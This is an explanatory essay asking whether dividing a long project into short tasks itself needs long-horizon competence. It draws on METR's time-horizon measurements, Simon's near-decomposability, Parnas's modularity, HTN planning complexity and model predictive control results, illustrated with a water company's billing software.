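# Does dividing up a long task itself require long-horizon competence?

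## What the planner argument says

People often finish long projects by dividing them into shorter tasks. An encyclopedia's editor assigns entries to different writers, and a shipyard builds a hull in sections. AI systems complete short tasks more reliably than long ones, so a developer who wants a year of work from a system that is reliable for an hour might try dividing it into hour-long tasks.

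The planner argument against this idea is that dividing a task into subtasks, or decomposition, itself takes long-horizon competence, the ability to carry a long task through. Some planner (a person, a model or a process) has to choose the subtasks and revise them, and someone has to combine the results from the executors, the people or models doing the subtasks. According to the argument, a system without long-horizon competence would divide the task badly and so gain little from dividing it.

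### A year of work, cut into hours

Suppose a water company needs new billing software that one skilled engineer could write in a year. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, counts a month as 167 working hours, so a year is about 2,000 hours. Much of that time goes into tasks that a competent person new to the project could finish in one sitting, such as reading a file of meter data, laying out the printed bill, or testing the refund screen, but the rest of the work is harder to list.

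Someone has to decide how to divide the work. The engineer could divide the system by function, with separate parts for meter readings, charges, bills and payments, or by customer, with everything for households in one part and everything for farms in another. Dividing by customer would confine a new tariff for farms to one part, while dividing by function would do the same for a redesign of the bills, so the better choice depends on changes that nobody has requested yet.

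Each part also needs a statement of what it must deliver to the others. Suppose the engineer decides that the meter part will pass on one total per month. In the seventh month, someone discovers that the company sometimes raises its prices on the 15th. The charges part now needs daily readings, but the meter part has been discarding them. Both executors followed their instructions. Somebody has to recognize that the fault lies in what the meter part was assigned to deliver, and then reopen work that both executors regard as finished.

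The next step is to combine the parts, which can produce errors even when each part has passed its own tests. For example, if one part rounds every line of a bill to the nearest penny and another rounds only the total, thousands of accounts will disagree by a penny or two.

The programmer Melvin Conway described this kind of work in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968). In his account, a team settles on a preliminary concept, delegates tasks according to it, and only afterwards coordinates the tasks and consolidates the results. The team therefore makes its main divisions of the work when it knows least about the project. Conway adds that every delegation narrows the range of designs the team can still pursue. A team may discover a better concept and reorganise, but Conway calls abandoning a creation "painful and expensive".

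### Task horizon

An AI system's task horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) and describes its current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, using estimates where it has no reliable timings. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. With *t* for the human time, *h* for the 50% horizon and *β* for the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), which equals one half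 when *t* = *h*. METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. On that suite GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, has a horizon of 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Later models reach many hours, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) warns that figures at the top of the range are noisy, because the suite has few very long tasks and many of those have only estimated lengths. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

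An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people; AI agents usually work several times faster. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its model of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. METR therefore leaves out the work that is easiest to divide and keeps the kind that the planner argument is about.

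However, METR's established suite consists of self-contained, well-specified tasks with automatic scoring, while METR acknowledges that most human tasks that last months require collaboration. METR has already decided where each task in the suite begins and ends and what counts as finishing it. In the billing project, those decisions are a large part of the planner's job, and a long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't show how well a system would make them.

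### The steps of the argument

Written out, the argument runs:

1. A long project does not arrive already divided. A planner has to choose the subtasks and state what each must deliver.
2. Whether the choice is good depends on how the parts affect one another across the whole project, and some of those effects appear only months later.
3. To choose well, and to notice and repair a bad choice, the planner has to judge distant effects, keep the whole in view, and go on doing both until the project ends.
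4. Doing this takes long-horizon competence.
5. A system that is reliable only on short tasks lacks that competence.
6. Such a system therefore cannot finish the project by dividing it, unless a more capable planner does the dividing.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to deny for the water company. Step 3 is easier to dispute, because quick feedback might make it unnecessary to judge distant effects. Step 5 is too, because a system might plan well and still be poor at long stretches of execution.

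The planning could be divided too, but then someone has to decide how to divide it. The same problem recurs at each higher level until there is either an agent that can manage the whole problem or a process that works without one. Critics raised much the same difficulty against factored cognition, the proposal to solve hard problems through many small pieces of thinking, each done by someone who knows little about the whole.

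The AI researcher Richard Ngo has put the opposing view most directly. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, rates AI systems against human experts who have a fixed time for each task, and supposes that a system able to match them over a year would beat people at nearly everything. Ngo writes that projects longer than a year can "almost always be decomposed into subtasks that don't require full global context". But this claim concerns a system that already works well for a year at a time, and Ngo lists "supervising large projects" among the things a system should manage only once it matches experts over a month. The claim therefore gives little support to the idea of building the billing system with one-hour workers.

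### Three abilities under one name

Long-horizon competence covers at least three abilities, and a person or a model can have one without the others.

Sustained execution means carrying out many dependent steps without an uncorrected error. Suppose an executor gets each one-hour piece of the billing system right 99% of the time, independently, and nobody checks the results. About 20 of the 2,000 pieces will be faulty, and the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^2000, or roughly two in a billion. Dividing the year of work into hours doesn't improve those odds unless someone catches each fault before other pieces depend on it. The constant failure rate is a simplification. Ord suggested it as an explanation of METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), but *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* (2026), a post by a researcher who has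 worked at METR, reports that the fitted failure rate falls as a task goes on. It is also hard to know whether a model reaches 99% on hour-long work. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, which is more than its whole suite contains.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* isolates sustained execution in language models by giving them the knowledge and the plan, so that they only have to carry out the steps. Larger models still carried out significantly more turns correctly. Models can therefore differ in execution even when they do no planning.

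Foresight means judging now how a choice will affect results much later. Keeping the daily meter readings in the first month, in case someone needs them in the seventh, takes foresight. Writing a long series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing also seems to take it, and *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Nate Soares, 2023) gives this as a typical long-horizon task. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that a writer can decide first what will happen, note it down, and then plant the hints. He asked which of those steps was supposed to be hard. His method works because a novelist controls the ending, but the water company's engineer can't decide next year's prices in advance.

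A global view means keeping track of how the parts of a project depend on one another. One commenter on Ngo's post had worked on the early design of a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two of puzzling over the design, the commenter could hear a suggestion to use a laser with lower peak power and list what it would improve, what it would harm and how to limit the harm, taking about a second for each answer. The commenter attributed this ability to the months spent building up concepts for that particular device.

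Researchers have also divided long-horizon competence in other ways. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* lists persistence, dexterity and adaptability as the abilities that long-horizon performance grows from, and *5 hypotheses* adds managing time and resources, including knowing when to drop a failing approach. The split between execution, foresight and a global view is the useful one for the planner argument, because versions of the argument differ in which of the three they require.

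### Three versions

On the **long-planner version**, one agent needs a horizon as long as the project. That agent must have foresight, keep the whole project in view throughout the year, and keep executing well itself, since planning is a chain of decisions in which an early mistake can spoil later ones. In support, Soares argues that an experimenter cannot write out a full plan in advance, because the plan would need a branch for every possible result, and the right response to a surprising result is often to rethink the subject. The project therefore needs a reasoner that stays with it and interprets results as they come in.

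A second commenter on Soares's post asked why one couldn't just ask the reasoner for the best next action at each point. This leads to the **brief-planner version**, in which some agent needs skill at dividing the work, but only for short periods. An architect might spend a day on the billing project at the start and an hour every Friday, reading the written record and adjusting the plan, and it could be a different architect each week. This version requires foresight and a view of the whole project when decisions are made, but hardly any sustained execution. The lidar case poses a difficulty for this version. If the Friday hour goes well only because the architect has spent months learning things that aren't written down, a newcomer with the same files will do worse.

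METR's rule for counting tasks helps distinguish these two versions. If each Friday's decisions need only the written record, the planner does a one-hour task about fifty times. But if they make sense only to someone who lived through the earlier Fridays, the planner is doing one long task with gaps in it.

The **no-planner version** drops the premise that somebody must plan. No agent needs a long horizon or special skill at dividing the task, as long as local choices get good feedback. For example, programmers might each change whatever part of the billing system they like, while an automatic test recalculates every bill from the past five years and rejects any change that makes the match with the old bills worse. Nobody foresaw the price rise on the 15th, but if such a rise occurred in those five years, the test will expose the missing daily readings. Executors must still complete their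 own short pieces, but otherwise no single agent needs any of the three abilities, because the test replaces a global view and catches errors before they pile up. The feedback must come soon, however, and correctly show which changes are improvements. A test against old bills can't check how the system handles a tariff that the company has yet to invent. For some work, success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction.

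### A good division can exist without anyone being able to find it

Once the billing system is running, an engineer can divide the year's record into 2,000 hours and write instructions for each hour that would have let a stranger do the work. So a good decomposition of the project exists. But nobody could have written it in the first week, because the instructions for the first month depend on what people learned in the seventh month.

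Read literally, Ngo's claim that long projects can almost always be decomposed means that a decomposition exists, while the planner argument is about finding one. Ngo's own example of a very long project, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, illustrates the difference. For more than three centuries, mathematicians had the statement of the theorem but no list of subtasks that would add up to a proof. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, which gave mathematicians a definite piece of work to attempt, and Andrew Wiles took it up. Anyone can now read the proof as a series of lemmas and hand them out one by one, but finding that series was most of the achievement.

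How much this matters for a given project depends on how long it takes to discover that a division is bad. A planner who can test ten divisions in a day needs little insight, but one who learns in the seventh month that the first division was wrong gets perhaps two tries. The distinction also limits what an experiment can show. If researchers supply the division and the models succeed, the result is evidence that the models can carry out a good division, but not that they can find one.

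### Why it matters for AI risk

Many people treat long-horizon ability as a warning sign, and some AI companies build related thresholds into their safety policies. Soares connects it with goals: a system that succeeds at long tasks must keep steering towards a target whatever obstacles appear, and Soares calls that wanting something, in a behavioural sense. Christiano replied that a system may pursue whatever its prompt asks for and have no lasting aim of its own. People now cite METR's chart of rising horizons as evidence in such debates, although, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out, it does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover. The planner argument affects how to read a low number on that chart. If the long-planner version is correct, a system made of many short-horizon agents cannot finish a year-long project, and testing the most capable single agent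 gives a fair idea of what the whole system can do. If a short-horizon planner is enough, or none is needed, a thousand copies of a one-hour system could divide up and finish work that no single copy could, and testing one agent would understate what the system can do.

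## Formal results on how hard it is to divide a problem well

Mathematical models of problem solving help with two parts of the planner argument, namely how much a good division saves and how much work it takes to find one. Most of these models come from automated planning, the branch of AI that studies how to find a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. These planning models start from a full list of possible actions and a definite goal, and the water company has neither on its first day.

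### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, gave a classic account of why division helps in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so he loses only a few parts' work when he answers the phone. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption at each part, Tempus finishes a watch in about 4 of every 100,000 attempts, while Hora finishes nine in ten of his subassemblies. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. The figure is rough, and including the time Hora spends on completed subassemblies as well as interrupted ones brings it closer to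 2,000.

Hora's watch divides into stable subassemblies of ten parts because he designed it that way. Simon's calculation leaves out the time Hora spent on the design, which is the time the planner argument is about. But Simon also thought that stable subassemblies could arise without a designer. In evolution, chance combinations that hold together become the building blocks of later ones.

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the parts within each subsystem affect one another strongly but the subsystems affect one another only weakly. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in each room reach the same temperature within hours, almost regardless of conditions in other rooms. The rooms take days to even out, and during that time one thermometer per room is enough to follow the temperature of the whole building.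 In general, the subsystems behave almost independently in the short run, and in the long run each depends on the others only through some total or average.

The engineer who had the meter part pass on one total per month assumed that the billing system needed no other information about water use. The price rise on the 15th made that assumption false, because the charges now depended on how much water each customer had used before and after the rise.

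Simon conceded that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all conceivable systems, but argued that they are common in nature, economies and organisations. If so, a good division will often exist for a planner to find.

### What good subgoals save

Suppose a puzzle offers *b* possible moves at each step and its solution takes *d* moves. A program that tries every sequence has to examine about *b*^*d* of them. If someone supplies subgoals (positions to reach along the way) that split the solution into *k* equal segments, the program can search each segment separately and examine about *k*·*b*^(*d*/*k*) sequences in total. With three moves per step and a solution of twelve moves, the undivided search covers 3^12 = 531,441 sequences, while four segments of three moves need only 4 × 3^3 = 108. According to *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, planning at several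 levels of detail can, under favourable assumptions, cut the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution.

However, the subgoals have to be in the right places. If they split the twelve moves into segments of nine, one, one and one, the program has to try 19,692 sequences. If they are evenly spaced but two neighbouring segments interfere with each other, so the program must solve them together, it has to try 783.

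A subgoal that leads nowhere does more damage. Suppose the program reaches its third subgoal and then finds that none of the 27 sequences in the last segment leads to the solution. It has used up its 108 sequences, and the failure doesn't show which subgoal was wrong. If there are ten plausible candidates for each next subgoal, and only the last segment reveals which were good, the program may have to search 1,111 segments, or about 30,000 sequences. If nothing narrows down the candidates, they include all 27 positions that the program can reach in three moves, every time. It then faces 27^4, or 531,441, possibilities, as many as without subgoals, so dividing the problem saves nothing without some knowledge of where to put the subgoals.

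For some problems, there is no known set of subgoals that a solver can reach one at a time without undoing earlier ones. Korf (1985) gave the example of the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube, where every known method temporarily undoes parts already solved. Korf's program searched for macro-operators, which are stored sequences of moves that disturb the finished parts and then restore them.

### Downward refinement

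Some planning programs first make an outline by solving a simplified version of the problem that ignores certain conditions. They then use the steps of the outline as subgoals for the full plan. A set of simplifications has the downward refinement property if, whenever the full problem has a solution, the program can fill in every outline that solves the simplified problem without changing the outline. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, call this a strong requirement that is "not often met in practice".

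An outline of the billing project is short because it leaves details out, and one of those details may make it unworkable. For the project to have the property, every outline that looked workable in the first week would have to work with every tariff rule, bank format and old type of meter that came up later. For some formal planning problems, *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) gives conditions that guarantee the property and that a program can check quickly in advance. The water company has no such test because nobody has written down all the conditions that its outline ignores.

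Bacchus and Yang also worked out what happens without the property. In their model, each outline has the same chance of being workable at the next level of detail. The program wastes little effort if that chance is high, because it rarely has to go back, or if it is very low, because bad outlines fail almost at once. It wastes the most in between, when many outlines fail only after the program has filled in much of the detail. For example, if there are ten ways to fill in each outline and half of them are workable at the next level, each further level multiplies the wasted work by about five. In their experiments with two planning programs, using outlines was sometimes slower than planning without them.

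The billing outline lasted six months before it failed, which puts it in the middle range, where planning takes a lot of work. In the model, a program with a given set of chances usually does better if the levels most likely to cause failure come early. A planner can likewise look into the riskiest details first, such as the tariff rules, and leave the layout of the printed bill for later. This takes some judgement about where the risks are, but not a year of continuous attention.

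### How hard it is to find the best division

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning resembles the way a manager delegates. The program starts with some tasks and a set of methods for breaking tasks into smaller ones. For example, flying to New York breaks down into buying a ticket, going to the airport and boarding the plane. The program applies these methods until only basic actions remain, and it must then put the actions in an order that satisfies all the constraints.

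Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, proved that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a plan exists. A program that tries every breakdown will eventually find a plan if there is one, but may run forever if there is none. The problem remains undecidable even if every recipe has at most two subtasks in a fixed order. The proof requires that recipes can lead back to the same task and that the subtasks of different tasks can interleave. The problem becomes decidable if the recipes never loop, as in manufacturing, where workers make the components before they combine them, or if the program must finish each task before it starts the next. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* shows that it also becomes decidable if the program can insert tasks that no recipe calls for.

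The theorem is less damaging to the idea of dividing up a project than it sounds. A deadline limits how many actions a project can include, so a program could in principle check every plan, although there may be far too many to check in practice. In HTN planning, somebody has also already supplied the recipes. Erol and colleagues concluded that interactions between tasks are the hardest part of HTN planning, so the result is more about fitting the pieces together than about choosing where to divide.

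Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, studied how to divide a problem for a program that plans by value iteration. The program passes repeatedly over all possible states, improving its estimate of each state's value every time. An option is a ready-made action of several steps, such as walking from a particular spot to the exit, and good options let the program finish in fewer passes. Jinnai and colleagues proved that two tasks are NP-hard: finding the smallest set of options that keeps the number of passes below a given limit, and finding the set of a given size that needs the fewest passes. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The result holds even when every action has a predictable outcome. Choosing options one at a time can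 miss the best set, because the best single option may not belong to the best pair.

Jinnai and colleagues also devised faster methods that find nearly optimal options when outcomes are predictable, but even these take more computation than solving the original problem without options. Searching for the ideal division of a one-off task can therefore take more computation than it saves, although the search might be worthwhile if many later tasks reuse the result.

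In a small test on an 11-by-11 grid divided into four rooms, the best options started close to the bottlenecks, the squares that most routes pass through. Starting options at the bottlenecks themselves, a rule of thumb that takes little computation, came close to the best possible performance, especially when the program could have only a few options.

Landmarks show the same gap between the worst case and ordinary practice. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that works. Suppose block D sits on block C, and the goal is to have C on A and B on D. One landmark is that C has nothing on top of it. A program that uses this landmark won't put B on D first and then have to take both off again. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, proved that recognising a landmark is in general as hard as determining whether any plan exists.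 They then wrote a program that finds some of the landmarks by approximate methods and uses them to cut a task into small pieces. They tested it in eight domains with two versions of the planner FF and with another planner, LPG. Both versions of FF consistently ran faster, and LPG ran faster in about half the domains, usually with slightly longer plans.

### Dividing by what might change

In these models, a division is better the more computation it saves, but a software designer also has to consider how well it will cope with new requirements. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two designs for a small indexing program. The program reads lines of text, generates every version of each line that can be made by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the versions alphabetically. The first design, which Parnas thought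 resembled what most programmers would propose, follows the flowchart, with separate modules, or parts, for reading the lines, shifting the words, sorting and printing. In the second, each module hides a design decision from the rest. For example, only the line-storage module contains the details of how text is stored, and other modules call it to get a particular character in a particular word.

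Parnas then listed decisions that might change, such as how characters are packed into memory. Changing that decision would require changes to every module of the flowchart design but to only one module of the alternative. The two designs divide the work differently, but the finished programs could be identical when they ran. Parnas advised designers to start by listing difficult decisions and decisions that are likely to change, and then to design each module to hide one of them from the others.

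If the water company's engineer had followed this advice, the meter part might have supplied the charges part with the amount of water used between any two dates, and the price rise on the 15th would have been a small change. But somebody would still have had to put billing dates on the list. Parnas himself made what he called a design error in a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two. His shifting module unnecessarily fixed the order of the shifted lines, which ruled out a version that produced them already sorted. His method therefore takes some foresight, but most of it goes into one question that an experienced designer could spend an afternoon on.

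### Hard to compute does not mean long-horizon

The hardness results show that finding a good division can take a lot of computation, but not that any one agent has to keep working on the problem for a long time. They therefore support the planner argument less than they first seem to. Checking whether a given set of options is good enough doesn't depend on the results for other sets, so a thousand workers could each check different ones. More generally, a computer runs any planning algorithm as a long series of tiny steps, each depending only on the current instruction and what is in memory. Short-lived workers who pass on good notes could run the same algorithm, as long as something catches their mistakes, such as a vote on each step.

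The results also apply equally to experienced planners and newcomers, since a problem remains NP-hard however long someone has worked on it. In practice, an experienced planner benefits from knowing which shortcuts work for problems of this kind. The question for the planner argument is whether that knowledge can only come from working through the project.

Dividing up a long task often doesn't require long-horizon competence when the kind of task is familiar. Lipovetzky and Geffner, in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, found that many standard test domains are provably easy when the goal is a single fact, and that a simple blind search could also divide goals made up of several facts into subgoals. Czechowski and colleagues (2021), in *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks*, trained a neural network to propose subgoals only a few steps ahead, which a standard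 search program then used to solve Rubik's Cubes and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Divisions can also be reused across projects. Parnas found that one set of modules worked for a compiler and for several kinds of interpreter, although these programs handle the same language in very different ways. Similarly, a planner who has never worked on a utility's billing system can copy how other utilities divide the work on theirs.

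A new kind of project has no such model to copy. The formal results are also less informative for such projects, because they take the possible actions and the goal as given, and working those out may be most of the job. The months the lidar designer spent building up concepts may have been work of this kind.

Simon named two guides to a search, previous experience and feedback. On a new kind of project, the planner has to rely mostly on feedback. Simon illustrated its value with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it by trial and error takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average, but if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 are enough. The clicks would let ten people who had never met each set one dial and leave, whereas one person working without them for a lifetime would almost certainly fail. Planning a short way ahead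 works well when a project gives early and reliable feedback, but the billing project's most important feedback came in the seventh month.

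## Formal results on planning a short way ahead and replanning

In the brief-planner version of the argument, a different architect could take charge of the year-long billing project every Friday. Each would need to plan only the next month. The team would work for a week, and then the next architect would make a new plan from wherever the project stood. Engineers use this method, called receding-horizon planning, to control chemical plants and power grids, and control theorists have proved how close it comes to the best full-length plan under various conditions.

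### The receding-horizon loop

The engineers' version, model predictive control (MPC), repeats four steps:

1. Measure the current state of the system.
2. Using a model of the system, find the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost over the next *N* steps. This stretch is the window, and *N* is the look-ahead.
3. Carry out only the first action.
4. Move the window forward one step and start again.

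For example, the controller of an office boiler might plan the next twelve hours, follow the plan for fifteen minutes, then measure the temperature and plan again. It starts heating at five in the morning because its plan includes people arriving at eight. If the cleaners have left a door open, the next measurement will be lower than predicted and the next plan will allow for it. Engineers keep the planning window short because computing time grows rapidly with its length (Pannek and Worthmann, 2011, *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints*).

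Some planners replan only when something goes wrong. This lets them correct a plan, but doesn't by itself prepare them for surprises. *POrTAL* (2025) gives the example of a robot looking for a cup that may be on a desk or on the kitchen table. A planner called FF-Replan generally sends the robot to the desk first, and the robot has to go back if the cup isn't there. A better plan would check the table on the way to the desk.

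### How much a short look-ahead can lose

Suppose the boiler's cost at each step measures how far the building is from the right temperature, and that from any state the controller could cut this cost by at least 20% per step. It could then reduce the cost to at most *σ*^*n* times its starting value after *n* steps, with *σ* = 0.8. For systems like this, *Analysis of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes with time varying control horizon* (Grüne, Pannek and colleagues, 2010) proved that if the controller looks *N* steps ahead and replans at every step, its total cost over an unlimited run is at most 1/(1 − *σ*^*N*) times the lowest possible. The total is therefore at most 49% above the lowest possible with a look-ahead of five steps, 12% with ten, and about 1% with twenty.

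The proof compares each plan with the one before it. Under the assumption, the planned cost over the window falls at every step by at least a fraction *α* = 1 − *σ*^*N* of the cost of the step just taken. The planned cost can't fall below zero, so *α* times the controller's total cost is at most the cost of its first plan. That plan covers only *N* steps, so its cost is no higher than that of the best plan of unlimited length.

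The result depends heavily on costs falling straight away. If the cost can start at up to double its minimum before falling at the same rate, the general formula of Grüne and colleagues gives no guarantee for a look-ahead shorter than 17 steps. At 20 steps, it guarantees only that the cost will be at most about three times the lowest possible. These figures are worst cases. Pannek and Worthmann describe a small system that a controller brings to rest with a look-ahead of three, although their condition holds for all the starting points they tried only when the look-ahead is at least four.

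A second group of results concerns how much distant events matter to the present decision. Na and Anitescu (2019), in *Exponential Decay in the Sensitivity Analysis of Nonlinear Dynamic Programming*, proved that the effect of a change at one time on the best decision at another shrinks exponentially with the time between them, at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the whole problem. If the effect shrinks by 20% per step, a change twenty steps away matters about 1% as much as a change now. One of their conditions is controllability, which roughly means that the planner can steer the system wherever it needs to go with limited effort. *Diffusing-Horizon Model Predictive Control* (2020) describes a case in which the decay becomes slower as the problem grows. Such results also describe how a good plan shifts when conditions change slightly, whereas a planner may be choosing between entirely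 different plans.

In some production problems, nothing that happens after a certain time can change the best decision today. Operations researchers call the period up to that time a forecast horizon. Ghate and Smith's *Optimal Backlogging Over an Infinite Horizon* derives a formula for the shortest forecast horizon in a factory that can store goods or deliver them late. Suppose that interest is 10% a year, storing an item for a day costs 1% of what it costs to make, and making one later never costs more than 1.5 times as much as today. Then demand more than 49 days away can't affect how much the factory should make today, because making those items later is always cheaper than storing them. If storage costs a tenth as much, the figure rises to 373 days. For the related problem of how much to order and when, *Minimal Forecast Horizons and a New Planning Procedure* reports that the shortest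 forecast horizon usually covers only a few orders.

Ghate and Smith call the limit on future production costs their most restrictive assumption because it excludes factories with limited capacity. A factory that might run out of capacity may have to build more, years in advance. In all these results, the planner can postpone a decision or repair a bad one at a limited loss.

### Twenty chances to change course

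Suppose a project lasts 20 steps and the planner can choose between two options at each step. Option A gives a reward of 1 per step. Option B gives −2 per step for five steps of groundwork and then 5 per step. Over the whole project, the rewards total 20 for A and −10 + 75 = 65 for B. The planner uses the receding-horizon loop and counts only the rewards inside its window.

| Look-ahead | Value of A in the window | Value of B in the window | Earned over 20 steps |
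|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −10 | 20 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 20 |
| 9 | 9 | 10 | 65 |
| 20 | 20 | 65 | 65 |

A planner that counts rewards over fewer than nine steps picks A every time it replans, despite twenty chances to change course. Nothing that happens while it follows A reveals the mistake, because every step gives a reward of 1, as predicted.

Lengthening the window from five steps to eight gains nothing, but lengthening it to nine more than triples the earnings. A longer investment needs a longer window. If B took ten steps of groundwork, it would still earn 30 against A's 20, but the planner would have to count 18 of the 20 steps to find that out. The boiler's guarantee doesn't cover B, whose costs come first. For objectives such as profit, *Stability and performance in transient average constrained economic MPC without terminal constraints* (Rosenfelder, Köhler and Allgöwer, 2019) relies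 on the "turnpike property", which means that the best plan reaches the best steady way of operating and stays there for a while, as a driver on a long trip uses the motorway. In the example, the best steady state is B after its groundwork, and the best plans of eight steps or fewer never reach it.

Storing the daily meter readings is an investment like B. It costs a little every month, starting with the first, and pays off when the price rises on the 15th. An architect who looks only one month ahead will drop the readings, and so will the next architect.

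### What the end of the window is worth

The short-sighted planner goes wrong because it treats half-finished groundwork as worthless when the window closes. It would do better if it added an estimate of what its position is worth at that point. The most it can earn from the remaining 19 steps is 67 after one step of B and 60 after one step of A. Given those values, a planner that looks only one step ahead compares −2 + 67 = 65 for B with 1 + 60 = 61 for A, and chooses B. The estimate can be rough, because each finished step of groundwork is worth 7 and any estimate above 3 leads to the right choice. But the planner can't use the same estimate throughout. With only eight steps left, for example, starting B would earn 5 and A would earn 8.

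*Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) gives a general bound for this repair. If *ε* is the largest error in the estimate, *H* is the number of steps the planner looks ahead, and *γ* is the factor by which it discounts each later step, the loss against the best plan is at most 2*γ*^*H* *ε*/(1 − *γ*^*H*). With *γ* = 0.99, the bound is 198 times the error when the planner looks one step ahead and 2.2 times when it looks 64 steps ahead. Looking further ahead can therefore make up for a poor estimate, but the bound assumes that the planner's model of the world is accurate. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) shows that with a learned model, looking further ahead reduces the harm from errors in the estimate but adds harm from errors in the model.

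The planner argument can be restated in terms of look-ahead. If a short look-ahead works only with a good estimate of everything beyond it, having that estimate might amount to long-horizon competence. Whether it does depends on where the estimate comes from.

One source is practice. In a simulation in *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, a humanoid figure had to get up from the floor. When the program only planned a short way ahead, the figure quickly sat up but never found the sequence of movements for standing. When the program still planned only a short way ahead but also learned from experience how promising different positions were, the figure consistently stood up after the equivalent of 96 seconds of practice.

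Acting at random can give a usable estimate of how good a sequence of actions is. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) studies a simple program that tries every sequence of *k* actions, finishes each attempt by acting at random until the end of the game, and repeats this *m* times. The program then takes the first action of the sequence with the best average result. The effective horizon is the smallest value of *k* + log_*A* *m* that lets the program find the best strategy at least half the time, where *A* is the number of available actions. This value is low when exhaustive search over a few steps and a modest number of random attempts are enough.

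Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the exact values for 155 games and puzzles with no element of chance, lasting 10 to 200 steps. In 104 of them, the program could play perfectly with *k* = 1. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found the best strategy in 80 of those 104 but in only 15 of the other 51. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. The effective horizon can stay low even when all the rewards come at the end, because the random attempts run to the end. But if only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the game.

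Random play solves the 20-step problem too, as long as the planner keeps its groundwork when it switches to A. Starting with B and then choosing at random earns about 27 on average, compared with 23 for starting with A. If a single step of A erased the groundwork, random play would rarely reach B's payoff, and the planner would have to try every sequence of eight steps before random play became useful.

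Even when the effective horizon is low, a planner may still need to take the distant future into account. The program Laidlaw and colleagues studied plays the game to the end thousands of times, restarting after each attempt. But nobody can run the billing project a thousand times, and a simulation of it would have to include next year's prices.

A planner can also get an estimate by giving extra weight to the last part of its window. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* that a large enough weight can make a controller reliable from any state that lets it get close to its target within the window. The same weighting works on the 20-step problem. If the planner looks six steps ahead and counts the sixth step four times, A is worth 9 and B is worth 10. If it looks only five steps ahead, no weight helps,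 because B earns nothing within the window.

For a one-off project, the most practical source of estimates of later value is often other people. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues trained AI agents to consider only the reward for their next action, but that reward included an overseer's judgement of how useful the action would be later. Even a noisy judgement could work well. However, the agent has no incentive to learn a good strategy whose benefits the overseer can't foresee. The water company's architects could use other people's judgement more simply, by following a rule such as "never throw away raw data". The rule is in effect an estimate, made by people who regretted deleting their data, that a project is worth more if it keeps its daily readings.

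So the estimate contains foresight, but the planner need not have produced it and can use it without sustained execution. This favours the brief-planner version over the long-planner version wherever people or programs have completed many similar projects. The long-planner version remains plausible for new kinds of project, where nobody has yet learned what a half-finished position is worth.

### When replanning works

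Replanning works best when feedback comes quickly. Until new information arrives, each new plan is based on the same knowledge as the last. The architects could have replanned every Friday for six months without learning that the charges part needed daily readings. They might have found this out in the second week by running a test that recalculated old bills.

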